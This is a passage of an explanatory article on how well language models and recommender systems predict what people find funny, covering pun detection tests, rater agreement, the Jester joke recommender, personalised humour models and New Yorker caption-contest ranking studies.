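# Humour and machine learning: how well language models predict what people find funny

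## What it means to predict that something is funny

Computational humour is the branch of computer science that deals with jokes, puns, captions and other things people make to amuse each other. Its early programs followed rules. JAPE, which Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie presented in 1994, made punning riddles by filling fixed templates from a dictionary database (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025, *Who's Laughing Now?*). Current research mostly uses large language models, programs that learn to continue a text by training on very large amounts of writing and can then answer questions about it. Researchers want these models to predict, among other things, whether people will find a given joke, caption or short story funny.

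Researchers can only check a prediction that something is funny by asking people, so each study needs an audience, meaning the people whose ratings or choices count as the right answer. A prediction that is right for one audience can be wrong for another.

### Five tasks and one joke

"Predicting that something is funny" can mean several things, and one pun is enough to distinguish them: "Drinking too much of a certain potent potable may require a leave of absinthe." The pun is one of 1,999 short texts in *ExPUNations* (Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues, 2022). Five raters from a professional team assessed each text.

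*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) defines humour detection as deciding whether a text is intended as a joke. A reader can recognise that intention without finding the text funny. All five raters said the absinthe line was a joke.

A funniness rating is the score one person gives one text, here on a scale from 1 (very unfunny) to 5 (very funny). The five raters gave the pun 3, 4, 2, 1 and 2.

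Ranking means comparing the absinthe pun with another text, for instance "Be true to your teeth, or they will be false to you", from the same collection. Only two of five raters considered that sentence a joke, and they gave it a 2 and a 1, so by these ratings the absinthe pun ranks higher.

Explaining the pun means pointing out that absinthe is a strong drink, that the word sounds like "absence", and that a leave of absence is time off work, which a heavy drinker might well need. The remaining task is writing a joke from scratch. Sun and colleagues made this somewhat easier by giving a model a few keywords and having it write a new pun around them.

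The incongruity-resolution theory of humour helps explain what the raters were reacting to. It holds that a joke breaks an expectation and then lets the audience find a sense in which the break fits. The reader of the pun expects "absence", finds a drink instead, and sees that the drink fits the start of the sentence. Surprise alone is not enough to make a joke funny. *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four experiments with 999 participants, in which Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found that people enjoyed comedy more when it was easy to process, largely because ease helped the incongruous parts make sense.

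The benign violation theory holds that people laugh at something that breaks a norm and at the same time seems harmless. Both conditions depend on the audience. A joke about drinking too much may be harmless to one reader and painful to another, and a third may not think it breaks a norm.

### Why success at one task does not carry over

In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) separately tested ChatGPT's ability to write, explain and detect jokes. They found that features typical of jokes could mislead it when it had to classify a text.

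Detection is probably the easiest of the five to get right for the wrong reason, because a model can learn what puns usually look like without recognising the wordplay. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) took 200 puns and ruined each one in four ways by replacing the punning word. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on", and the pun is lost if "dragon" becomes "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". All seven models tested correctly rejected roughly 80% or more of ordinary sentences without puns. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best on the ruined puns but rejected only 33% to 59% of them, depending on the kind of replacement.

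An older pun collection hid the problem. Among its test sentences, 173 contained a stock phrase like "Old bankers never die", and 171 of those were puns, so a model could classify almost all of them correctly by spotting the phrase. Newer, stronger models may mistake ruined puns for real ones less often, but the yes-or-no test still has the same weakness.

Explaining a joke is harder to fake, but it has little to do with taste. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumorBench, a test that scores only explanations. For each of about 300 captioned cartoons, the test lists the facts that any correct explanation must contain. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote", and a model has to mention both the old insult to politicians and the double meaning of "weasel". OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of these facts.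 An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of people, graded the explanations. It agreed with human experts 92% of the time and its errors tended to be lenient, so the true figure may be a little lower.

Models trained to reason only on mathematics, science or code also beat their base versions on HumorBench, which suggests that understanding a joke is largely a reasoning problem. The score doesn't measure whether anyone finds the joke funny. A model could explain the absinthe pun perfectly and still predict a rating of 5 for it.

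How well models explain a joke depends on the type of joke. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) tested eight models on explaining 600 jokes, and none could reliably explain every type. The models did best on puns that use two meanings of one word. They did worse on puns that depend on sound, as the absinthe line does, probably because they learn from spelling. They did worst on jokes about news and celebrities.

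Cartoon humour also depends on the picture. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides understanding it into three parts: seeing the picture, working out how the caption relates to it, and matching what people prefer. Errors divided along similar lines in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), where mistakes in matching a caption to its cartoon came mostly from misreading the picture, while mistakes in ranking captions came more often from interpreting and comparing the humour.

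Predicting what is funny does not seem to be a single ability, since different models lead on different tests. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on a set of visual humour tests. GPT-4o came first at picking the right caption for a New Yorker cartoon but ninth at telling whether an image is humorous. Extra reasoning also had mixed effects. One model's version with built-in step-by-step reasoning scored 66% at detecting dark humour, up from 49% without it, but 38% at filling in the missing words of memes, down from 50%.

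Writing jokes poses a separate difficulty, because a language model learns to produce likely continuations and a joke needs an unlikely one that turns out to fit. *OpenMic* (2026), which describes a system for generating stand-up comedy, lists common failures: the model gives away the link between the two meanings too early, explains the joke, or smooths over the ambiguity. Loakman and colleagues quote an example in their survey: "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time." The sentence uses "dock" in both senses, so the reader has nothing left to discover. A model may write a pun like this even if it can explain well what a pun is.

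### How researchers measure funniness

The most direct way to measure how funny people find a text is to have them rate it on a scale such as 1 to 5, though one person's 3 may be another person's 4. Crowd votes allow much larger collections. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) assembled over 250 million ratings of more than 2.2 million captions from the New Yorker's weekly contest. In a pairwise comparison, people judge which of two texts is funnier, so they don't have to decide what a 3 means. Games produce similar choices as a by-product of play. When a player picks the funniest of ten cards, the choice ranks that card above the other nine but leaves the order of those nine unknown.

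Most datasets then combine several people's answers into one rating per text. For scores, this is usually the mean. The absinthe pun gets (3 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 2.4, a score that no rater gave it. For yes-or-no questions, it is usually the majority label, the answer that more than half of the raters chose. Two of five raters thought the sentence about teeth was a joke, so its majority label is "not a joke". A model that answers "joke" is marked wrong, although two raters gave the same answer.

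Pairwise comparisons need a different kind of summary, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a single positive number, its strength, and predicts from two strengths how often one item beats the other:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose that 75 of 100 people prefer the absinthe pun to the sentence about teeth. Strengths of 3 and 1 fit this result, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Only the ratio matters, so 6 and 2 would also fit. Suppose that a third pun, "When artists dream in color it's a pigment of their imagination", beats the sentence about teeth two times out of three. Its strength is then 2, and the formula predicts that the absinthe pun would beat it 3 / (3 + 2) = 60% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. With thousands of items, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

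The drawback of this simplicity is that each text has the same strength for everybody. If half of a crowd always picks A and the other half always picks B, A and B get equal strengths, just as they would if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin.

### How far people agree, and what that does to a score

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people give the same answer beyond what chance would produce. A widely used measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

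alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement measure is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can take distance into account, so that ratings of 1 and 2 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2018), in *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, asked the same crowd about both intention and funniness. They gathered 27,282 tweets in Spanish, some from fifty humorous accounts and some at random, and asked visitors to a website whether each tweet they saw was meant to be humorous. Visitors who answered yes also rated the tweet with one of five emoji, from "not funny" to "excellent". The final set has 107,634 answers from about 1,300 people, or roughly four answers per tweet.

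Alpha was 0.57 for whether a tweet was intended to be humorous and 0.16 for how funny it was. This means that people disagreed 43% as much as chance would predict on the first question and 84% as much on the second. Castro and colleagues call the second result closer to random annotation and conclude that a machine will not be able to give a tweet a single value of funniness.

Some of that gap may come from how the study was set up. Only 27% of the tweets were judged humorous by majority vote, and even these scored an average of just 1.35 out of 5. When nearly all scores are near the bottom of the scale, small differences lower alpha a lot. Practice or care also matters. Among the eleven people who rated more than a thousand tweets each, alpha rose to 0.63 for intention and 0.26 for funniness. The wording of the question matters too. An earlier Spanish collection, whose website made it harder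 to tell "not humorous" from "not funny", reached an alpha of only 0.37 on the yes-or-no question.

Not every dataset shows such a sharp contrast. In the pun collection of Sun and colleagues, the average rank correlation between two raters (1 means identical orderings, 0 no relation) was low for both questions, at 0.32 for whether a text was a joke and 0.30 for how funny it was. People can agree reasonably well on explanations, however. When Loakman and colleagues had two outsiders re-score a sample of the models' explanations, alpha was 0.57 for accuracy and 0.55 for completeness, similar to the Spanish crowd's agreement on intention.

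Disagreement among raters limits the accuracy of any model that gives one answer per text. With the five ratings of the absinthe pun, a model that must predict a whole number can match at most two raters, by predicting 2. If it can predict 2.4 instead, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is still about one point on a five-point scale. Better training cannot remove that error because it comes from differences between the raters.

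The same goes for choices. In the invented example above, a model that always picks the absinthe pun over the sentence about teeth correctly predicts the choices of 75 out of 100 people. The same prediction is 75% accurate against individual choices and 100% accurate against the majority label. A reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it was measured against.

A model's score also needs to be compared with random guessing and with human performance. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the best score was 74.7% for telling whether an image is humorous and 82.3% for choosing a New Yorker caption. Random guessing would get 50% on the first task, which is a yes-or-no question, and 20% on the second, which offers five captions. People scored 85% and 94%. The best model on each task therefore covered about 71% of the distance between guessing and human performance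 on the images, and about 84% on the captions.

When the task is to predict how people will rate a joke, a model can beat a person who answers from personal taste simply by predicting the average rating. The five people who rated the absinthe pun typically differed from one another by 1.6 points, measured in the same way as the one-point error above, so the mean was a better guess at a rater's score than another rater's score was.

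## Jester: predicting one person's taste from other people's ratings

A joke's mean rating is a reasonable guess at how a stranger will rate it, but the guess is the same for everyone. Collaborative filtering predicts each person's rating separately, using the ratings of people who have rated jokes similarly. It assumes that people who agree about some jokes will tend to agree about others. Each prediction is judged against that one person's own rating.

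Jester, a website that recommended jokes, was an early system of this kind. Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001) built it at the University of California, Berkeley, and describe it in *Eigentaste*. They collected 40 jokes from friends and internet newsgroups, trying to avoid highly offensive ones, and had 80 friends and students rate them all. The first public version had about 150 registered users by the end of November 1998. After Wired News wrote about it, a rush of visitors took it offline for several days, because it searched everyone's ratings for each visitor's closest match, which took longer with every new user.

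The version that replaced it in March 1999 had 100 jokes and a faster method, Eigentaste. It gathered about 2.5 million ratings from 57,000 users.

### How Eigentaste works

Every visitor first rates the same ten jokes, called the gauge set, by clicking on a bar that runs from −10 to +10 and has about 200 distinguishable positions.

Gauge jokes are only useful if people disagree about them. An earlier recommender, GroupLens, had covered a humour newsgroup in which 75% of the jokes got the lowest rating. Its users' ratings correlated well, but Goldberg and colleagues argued that a shared dislike of bad jokes had pushed the correlations up. They picked their first gauge set partly by how much each joke's ratings varied.

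Eigentaste then adjusts each gauge rating for the joke's general popularity:

adjusted rating = (rating − mean rating of the joke) / standard deviation of the joke's ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely a joke's ratings spread. After this step, liking an unpopular joke is much stronger evidence of a visitor's taste than liking a joke that everyone likes.

Ten ratings per visitor are still awkward to compare, so the next step reduces them to two numbers by principal component analysis. It finds weighted sums of the ten ratings that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. If visitors who like joke A also tend to like B and dislike C, one sum that adds A and B and subtracts C can replace all three ratings. In the Jester data, the best two sums captured nearly half of the variation, though Goldberg and colleagues could find no intuitive meaning for either.

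Each visitor is now a point on a plane, with most points near the centre. Eigentaste draws a rectangle around all the points and divides it into four. It then divides each of the four pieces that meet at the centre into four, and repeats this step until there are 40 cells, the smallest where the points are densest. For each cluster, meaning the people in one cell, the system computes the mean rating of each of the 90 jokes outside the gauge set and ranks the jokes from highest to lowest.

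The system does all of this in advance. Once a new visitor has rated the ten gauge jokes, it only has to compute two coordinates, find the matching cell and return its list, which took about 3 milliseconds. The visitor's personal recommendation is still based on average ratings, but from a smaller group of people with more similar tastes.

### What personal prediction adds to the average

To test the method, Goldberg and colleagues split 18,000 random users into two groups and used one group's ratings to predict the other's. They measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings as a share of the 20-point scale.

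Using each joke's overall mean rating as the prediction for every visitor gave an error of 0.203, or about 4.1 points on the 20-point scale. Eigentaste's personal predictions had an error of 0.187, or about 3.7 points, an improvement of 8% or roughly a third of a point. Averaging the ratings of a visitor's 80 nearest neighbours gave the same error but took a hundred times as long. Copying the single nearest neighbour gave an error of 0.238, worse than using the overall mean, because one person's ratings are too noisy, even when that person has similar taste.

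Tastes could still differ considerably despite the 8% figure. Ten ratings reduced to two numbers make a crude profile, and some of the remaining error presumably comes from people who would rate the same joke differently on another day. Goldberg and colleagues also noted that film recommenders had errors of 0.192 to 0.207 when converted to the same measure, so jokes were not obviously harder to predict than films.

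Some of what a recommender learns about a person is how they use the rating scale, not what they find funny. One visitor may click near the top of the bar for anything mildly amusing, while another rarely goes above zero. Lemire (2005) modified several recommenders so that if a person shifted or stretched all their ratings, the predictions would shift or stretch in the same way. On the Jester ratings, a version of Eigentaste with this property outperformed Eigentaste 2.0 by 20%. Adjusting for a generous rater makes the predicted scores more accurate, but by itself it does not change which joke has the highest predicted score for that rater.

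The figures also come from a particular set of jokes and from people who had come to a joke website in the late 1990s and chosen to stay, rating 46 jokes on average. Eigentaste would place a visitor whose taste was rare in this group in a cell with users whose taste was not much like their own. A newly added joke has no ratings in any cell, so Eigentaste cannot recommend it sensibly until enough people have rated it. Until a new visitor has rated the ten gauge jokes, Eigentaste can use only the overall mean ratings.

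### Comparing a recommender with friends and partners

Even people who know each other well may not do better than a gain of a third of a point. In *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019), recommender systems predicted which jokes someone would find funny more accurately than strangers, friends and family members did.

Bloomberg View columnist Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in Valley News (2016), three years before the journal article appeared. The team recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a museum in Chicago, most of them friends or relatives. Both members of a pair rated the same 12 jokes at separate computers. They then swapped places, saw four of their partner's ratings, and predicted the other eight. The recommender also predicted eight ratings from four, but it could draw on the ratings of 454 people, including the participants in this study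 and earlier ones. The visitors predicted fairly well, but the recommender did clearly better.

According to *It's No Joke*, a post quoting a Forbes article about the research, the algorithm correctly picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the humans. The post mentions 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, 71% of whom had known each other for more than five years.

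The recommender and the spouse saw the same four ratings, but the recommender also had ratings from several hundred strangers, which a spouse may not know even if they know their partner well. Since the overall mean accounted for much of the predictive accuracy in Jester, part of the recommender's lead probably came from having data on which jokes are popular, so the lead does not prove that it captured the person's individual taste better than the spouse did.

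People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. That belief is reasonable enough for Eigentaste, because even its designers could not explain its two dimensions. A friend can give a reason, such as "you like silly animal jokes", even if the friend's advice is slightly worse.

### Taste in single words

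Predicting what someone will think of a joke that nobody has rated requires information about the joke itself. Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues (2019), in *Humor in Word Embeddings*, tried this with single words and short phrases. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300. A program learns these numbers from the contexts in which the word appears, so words used in similar ways get similar lists.

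Gultchin and colleagues began with 120,000 words and phrases and had crowd workers repeatedly choose the funniest of six until 216 were left. Next, 1,678 people in the United States went through the 216 in groups of six. Each person picked 36 funny words, then six of those, then one favourite. Averaging the embeddings of a person's 36 words gives 300 numbers that represent their sense of humour.

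A standard clustering program sorted the raters into five groups by these numbers alone. It had no information about their age or gender.

| Typical words | What the group favoured | Women | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| gobbledegook, kerfuffle, razzmatazz | funny sounds | 70.3% | 38.6 |
| tootsies, squeegee, doohickey | random-seeming nouns | 57.5% | 37.4 |
| crapola, schmuck, fugly | insults, slang and excrement | 53.8% | 42.3 |
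| codswallop, diktats, chokecherry | unfamiliar words | 52.4% | 37.2 |
| pussyfooting, dong, nutted | sexual meanings and odd combinations | 35.2% | 34.7 |

Women made up 53.4% of all raters, so the group that liked funny sounds was unusually female and the group that liked sexual meanings was unusually male. The group that liked sexual meanings was also younger than average, and the group that liked insults was older. When Gultchin and colleagues shuffled the raters at random ten million times, they never got differences as large as these four. Still, three in ten members of the most female group were men, so guessing a person's taste from gender alone would often be wrong.

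The same study has a neat test of individual taste, named after the comedian's rule "know your audience". It takes two people and the favourite word of each, say "poppycock" and "lollygag", and asks which favourite belongs to whom. The test uses only pairs of people in which neither had picked the other's favourite even in the first round, which was true of 60% of pairs. If r1 and r2 are the averaged embeddings of the two people's other funny words, and v1 and v2 the embeddings of the two favourites, the method gives the first word to the first person when

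(r1 − r2) · (v1 − v2) > 0

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The sum is positive when the first person's taste differs from the second person's in roughly the same direction as the first word differs from the second word.

Guessing would be right half the time. The method was right 68.2% of the time when it had 35 other words from each person, and 65.0% with only five. For the 1,004 pairs of people who had no funny words in common, it was right 78.1% of the time. A word's popularity cannot help, because each person must be matched with one of the two words. The test therefore isolates personal taste, unlike the Jester error and the contest with friends. The method also uses nobody's ratings of the two words being matched, so it could handle a new word. It is less certain that it would work for jokes, since a joke depends on how its words combine.

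### Models that include the rater

A group at Wrocław University of Science and Technology in Poland has built neural networks that use information about both the text and the person rating it. *Deep-SHEEP* (2022) presents four such models, which are perspectivist, meaning they are trained to predict each rater's judgement instead of one combined label. It tests them on four collections, including Jester, the funny words of Gultchin and colleagues, and the Spanish tweets of Castro and colleagues. The models did significantly better than ones that make the same prediction for everyone, and they still did better when random numbers replaced the representation of the text.

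The surprising result with random numbers arises because a model with no usable information about the text can still learn that one rater calls most things funny and another calls almost nothing funny. This helps a great deal in predicting yes-or-no answers, just as allowing for generous raters helped on Jester.

The group's later paper, *From Generalized Laughter to Personalized Chuckles* (Bielaniewicz and Kazienko, 2023), describes several designs that show more clearly what the models store about a person. SHEEP-Formula gives each person one number, computed from how their past ratings compare with other people's. SHEEP-Simple learns an adjustment for each person and for the words of the text. SHEEP-Medium learns a list of numbers for each person, so in principle it can capture that someone likes puns but dislikes political jokes.

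Their largest reported gain was 34 points of macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the classes "funny" and "not funny". It came from training SHEEP-Medium on individual ratings from five collections combined instead of from one. Both versions include the rater, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of knowing the user. On the Spanish tweets, the largest gain from combining collections was under 9 points, and on the single words there was hardly any.

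The 34-point gain also comes from an odd dataset of edited news headlines, listed as having five raters who each judged all 14,886 items. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced the dataset, and it is unlikely that the same five people rated every headline. If the five "raters" are columns that many workers filled in, the model had no individual tastes to learn there.

These models can predict ratings for new texts, since Bielaniewicz and Kazienko tested them only on texts absent from training. But the models already had other ratings from the same people. A new user has no profile until they have rated something, a problem that Jester's ten gauge jokes were meant to solve.

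### Learning a judge's taste from examples

A large language model can take a person's past ratings in its instructions, without further training, though work on this is recent. Bielaniewicz's doctoral thesis on personalised humour recognition, *Wykorzystanie metod personalizacji w zadaniu rozpoznawania treści humorystycznych* (2024), found that personalised models suited individual preferences better than ChatGPT-3.5. The thesis treats ChatGPT as a general method that does not tailor its answer to the reader, so the result shows the value of information about the rater more than any weakness of language models. *LikeBench* (2025) measures a related skill, whether a chatbot's replies fit a user's humour. Its scoring guide runs from 1, for jokes that ignore the user's preferences, to 5, for a reply that recognises a sarcastic remark and builds on it.

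Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, directly tested prediction from past choices, though the judge was another model. Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict which of two cards GPT-4o would find funnier as the completion of a sentence. Winter and Lakhany showed each pair of cards in both orders and repeated the questions until they had 244 cases in which the two models consistently preferred opposite cards. They used 147 for the test and drew examples from the other 97.

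When asked for its own preference, Claude picked GPT-4o's card 0.7% of the time, a low rate that the experiment's design ensured. Telling Claude to choose for an unnamed judge raised the rate to 19.0%, and naming GPT-4o as the judge raised it to 25.9%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Giving Claude examples of GPT-4o's past choices raised it to 72.8%, and adding GPT-4o's reasons raised it to 82.3%.

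Past choices clearly helped far more than a description of the judge. It is harder to tell how much Claude learned about GPT-4o's taste, because in every test case the right answer was the card Claude liked less. Claude could have scored close to 100% by reversing its own preference, and the examples may have partly taught it to do that. A test with human judges would need to include cases where the model and the person agree. It would also need to handle people who change their minds, whereas Winter and Lakhany removed every case in which either model's choice was unstable.

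## The New Yorker caption contest: learning the taste of one crowd

Jester predicted each user's taste separately. The New Yorker, an American weekly magazine, runs a cartoon caption contest that has collected hundreds of millions of votes. The votes on each cartoon are combined into one ranking of its captions. A model that predicts this ranking well has learned the average taste of the readers who vote.

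### How readers rank several thousand captions

Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015) reported more than 5,000 entries a week, and Zhang and colleagues later put the number at about 7,000. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner.

Radev and colleagues compared a dozen automatic methods for finding the funniest entry. The best signs of a funny caption were negative sentiment, a focus on people, and wording similar to that of many other entries. The last makes some sense, since a joke that many readers thought of is probably one that many will get.

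For about eight years, readers could also rate the entries online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". The mean of these votes determines a caption's rank. Zhang and colleagues counted between 500,000 and a million votes a week. Nobody could rate 7,000 captions, so a method called a multi-armed bandit chose which ones to show. It showed captions less and less as they became unlikely to turn out to be the best. Leading captions received 1,000 to 5,000 votes each and unlikely ones fewer than 100, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the rest.

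### Editors' taste and readers' votes

The editors who pick the contest's finalists may not share the taste of the readers who rate the entries. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) measures the two groups' tastes separately. It turns 14 years of contests into three tests. In the matching test, a model has to pick out a cartoon's own caption when it is mixed with four finalists from other contests. In the ranking test, it has to tell a finalist from another entry for the same cartoon. In the third test, it has to explain the joke.

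For some ranking pairs, the better caption was one that the editors had chosen. For others, it was one that the crowd had rated highly. The percentages of correct answers differed between the two:

| | Editors' choices | Crowd's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 64.6 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4, shown five examples | 68.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 64.8 |
| T5, fine-tuned on captions without cartoons | 64.5 | 59.4 |

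The three people, two of whom co-wrote the study, agreed with the crowd more often than with the editors, by 19 points. Each judged only about 100 pairs, so a difference of a few points between them and a model means little, but the 19-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

In the last row, T5, a language model from Google, predicted the editors' choices as well as the three people did, even though it was given neither the cartoons nor any description of them. Hessel and colleagues had already removed entries that were easy to recognise as poor from the text alone, so the editors apparently preferred a style of writing that a model could detect without the cartoon.

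With five examples in its instructions, GPT-3 was right about 55% of the time for both audiences. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task, raised this to 69.8% for the editors and 64.8% for the crowd.

Editors' standards may be easier to state than a crowd's. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, including humour. They compared models trained directly on people's choices with models given only scores on written criteria. The models using written criteria came closest to the directly trained ones where experts had picked the best texts from a pool, and fell furthest behind where a community had voted. This pattern covers fields as different as mathematics and journalism, so it only indirectly supports the explanation for captions.

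Hessel and colleagues warn against treating the editors' selections as the truth about what is funny. They also note that their tests concern average preferences, not individual ones.

### Easier and harder pairs

Later studies used only the crowd's ranking. In the easier version of the task, a model sees two captions for the same cartoon, one from ranks 1 to 10 and one from ranks 1000 to 1009, and must pick the one voters preferred. Guessing is right half the time, and versions of GPT-4 reached only about 67% in work by Hessel, Zhang and their colleagues. Human experts did much better.

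*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* added a harder version that pairs a caption from ranks 30 to 39 with one from ranks 300 to 309. With about 6,000 entries a week, a caption ranked 300th is in the top 5%, so both captions in a harder pair did well. Some pairs may be in the wrong order, because the bandit method collects most of its votes on the captions competing for first place.

The study split 379 contests into 279 for training and 100 for testing. The team then tried to improve GPT-4o's predictions with better descriptions of the cartoons, explanations of the jokes, and information about the voters' taste.

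### Better descriptions and explanations

The models in this study read descriptions of the cartoons, not the images. GPT-4o had written many of these descriptions, and the team found errors in 89 of the 379. One cartoon shows two snakes meeting while one of them swallows an animal like a calf, but GPT-4o had described a turtle and a snake. A caption about eating would make no sense with that description.

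The team gave GPT-4o feedback on its mistakes until the descriptions were accurate, and also had it write a separate description of what was odd about each scene. With the corrected descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the easier pairs rose from 70% to 73%.

Next, the team added an explanation of each caption. Explanations by GPT-4o itself lowered accuracy to 71%. Explanations by o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, raised it to 76%. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke.

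GPT-4o had an accurate description of the scene and usually a good explanation of both jokes, but it still chose the less popular caption about a quarter of the time. The team suspected that GPT-4o understood the captions but that its preferences differed from the voters'.

### Nine imaginary readers

Persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a certain kind of person, is the easiest way to adapt it to someone else's taste. The team wrote nine personas. One was a white male lawyer in his fifties who grew up in New York City and had long read the magazine. Another was the same except that she was a woman. Others included a literature student, a computer science student who entered every contest, an eight-time winner, and Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest.

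GPT-4o scored 73.5% both without a persona and when playing Mankoff. Its best result was 76.5%, as the female lawyer. That three-point gain is only six of the test's 200 pairs, and the best of nine personas could easily gain that much by chance.

The personas had inconsistent effects on other models. Every persona lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, from 70% to between 58% and 67%. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rose from 68% to 74% with the male lawyer persona but only to 69% with the female one. GPT-4o and o3-mini were more accurate with the female lawyer than with the male one. Most of these differences are probably noise, because there is no obvious reason why changing one word should help one model and hurt another.

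A one-sentence description may be too short to evoke a real person. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested longer personas on 49 caption contests. These were life stories of several paragraphs, which language models had written by answering questions from a real interview project. For each contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 20 choices with these life stories and 20 with short lists of characteristics such as age.

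With life stories, the majority of the model's 20 choices matched the human winner in 59.2% of contests, compared with 51.0% with short personas. The difference is only four contests, well within the margin of error. The share of individual choices that went to the human winner rose from 52.0% with short personas to 59.8% with life stories, a gain that chance would rarely produce. This result is clearer because it uses all 20 choices instead of only their majority. Longer personas therefore seem to help, but the model still chose the human favourite only about six times in ten.

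### Fine-tuning on 5,580 pairs

The team's other method was to train GPT-4o on the voters' preferences. For each of the 279 training cartoons, the team drew ten easier and ten harder pairs of captions, 5,580 pairs in all. The model received the cartoon's description, the two captions and their explanations, and learned to pick the caption that the crowd had ranked higher. The team then tested it on cartoons outside the training set.

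| | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 65.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1, prompted | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
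| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the predictions, but the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-4o scored 67.3% with the best persona, five examples and o1-preview's explanations, but the same combination had scored 76.5% on the 200 pairs of the persona test. The gain from fine-tuning is 15 points over the lower score and 6 over the higher one.

It is also unclear what GPT-4o learned about the voters. It may have learned which kinds of jokes they enjoy, or it may have relied partly on cues such as length and polish. T5 must have used such cues in the work of Hessel and colleagues, where it predicted the crowd's choices with 59.4% accuracy without any cartoons, but they were too weak there to explain an accuracy close to 82%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on captions alone would show how much they contribute here.

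### Did the model beat the experts?

The five experts included cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts connected with the contest. Mankoff had the best result of the five, at 85.3%, compared with 82.4% for the fine-tuned model. The researchers write in the main text that the model slightly underperforms him, but in the caption to their results table they wrongly write that it outperforms even the best expert. The model beat the average expert on both kinds of pairs, but not the best expert or the experts' majority vote.

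Even these small differences are not very reliable. Each expert judged 50 cartoons, with one pair of each kind per cartoon. Mankoff's result presumably includes more pairs, since 85.3% of 50 is not a whole number. The experts compared captions ranked 1 and 1000, while the model's pairs could include any caption from the top ten, so the experts' pairs may have been slightly easier.

More importantly, the experts and the model had different tasks. The researchers asked the experts to choose the caption that was "the funniest for the cartoon", then counted a choice as an error when it differed from the crowd's. The model had trained on thousands of the crowd's preferences. "Expert-level" here means that the model agrees with the voters about as often as an expert does. An expert who tried to predict the vote might do better than one who picked their own favourite.

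Two experts chose the same caption 77% of the time on the easier pairs of captions and 68% on the harder ones. Experts agreed with each other about as often as with the crowd on the easier pairs, and somewhat more often on the harder ones. The difference on the harder pairs may reflect a professional taste that voters do not fully share.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o is a preference model, trained on human choices to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. The team suggests using it to improve caption writing, for instance by having a model write many captions and keeping the one predicted to be most popular. This could be useful because Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude wrote worse captions than the top human contestants, and that common methods of training on preferences did little to close the gap. But the chosen captions would suit New Yorker voters, and other crowds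 might not share their taste.

Studies of caption writing also tend to use much smaller audiences. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 people rated captions from a new method and six existing methods on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method averaged 3.51 on cartoons from one collection and 3.38 on another, against 3.11 and 2.47 for the next best. Raters had to give a 1 to any caption irrelevant to the cartoon, so these scores partly measure whether a caption fits the cartoon.

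### Training a model to reason like a captionist

Fine-tuning on pairs of captions teaches a model which caption won but not why. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* describes an attempt to teach the reasoning as well. The researchers, most of them at Koç University in Istanbul, started with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of freely available Chinese models that can process images, and gave them the cartoons themselves. They trained the models in three stages based on the incongruity-resolution theory of humour.

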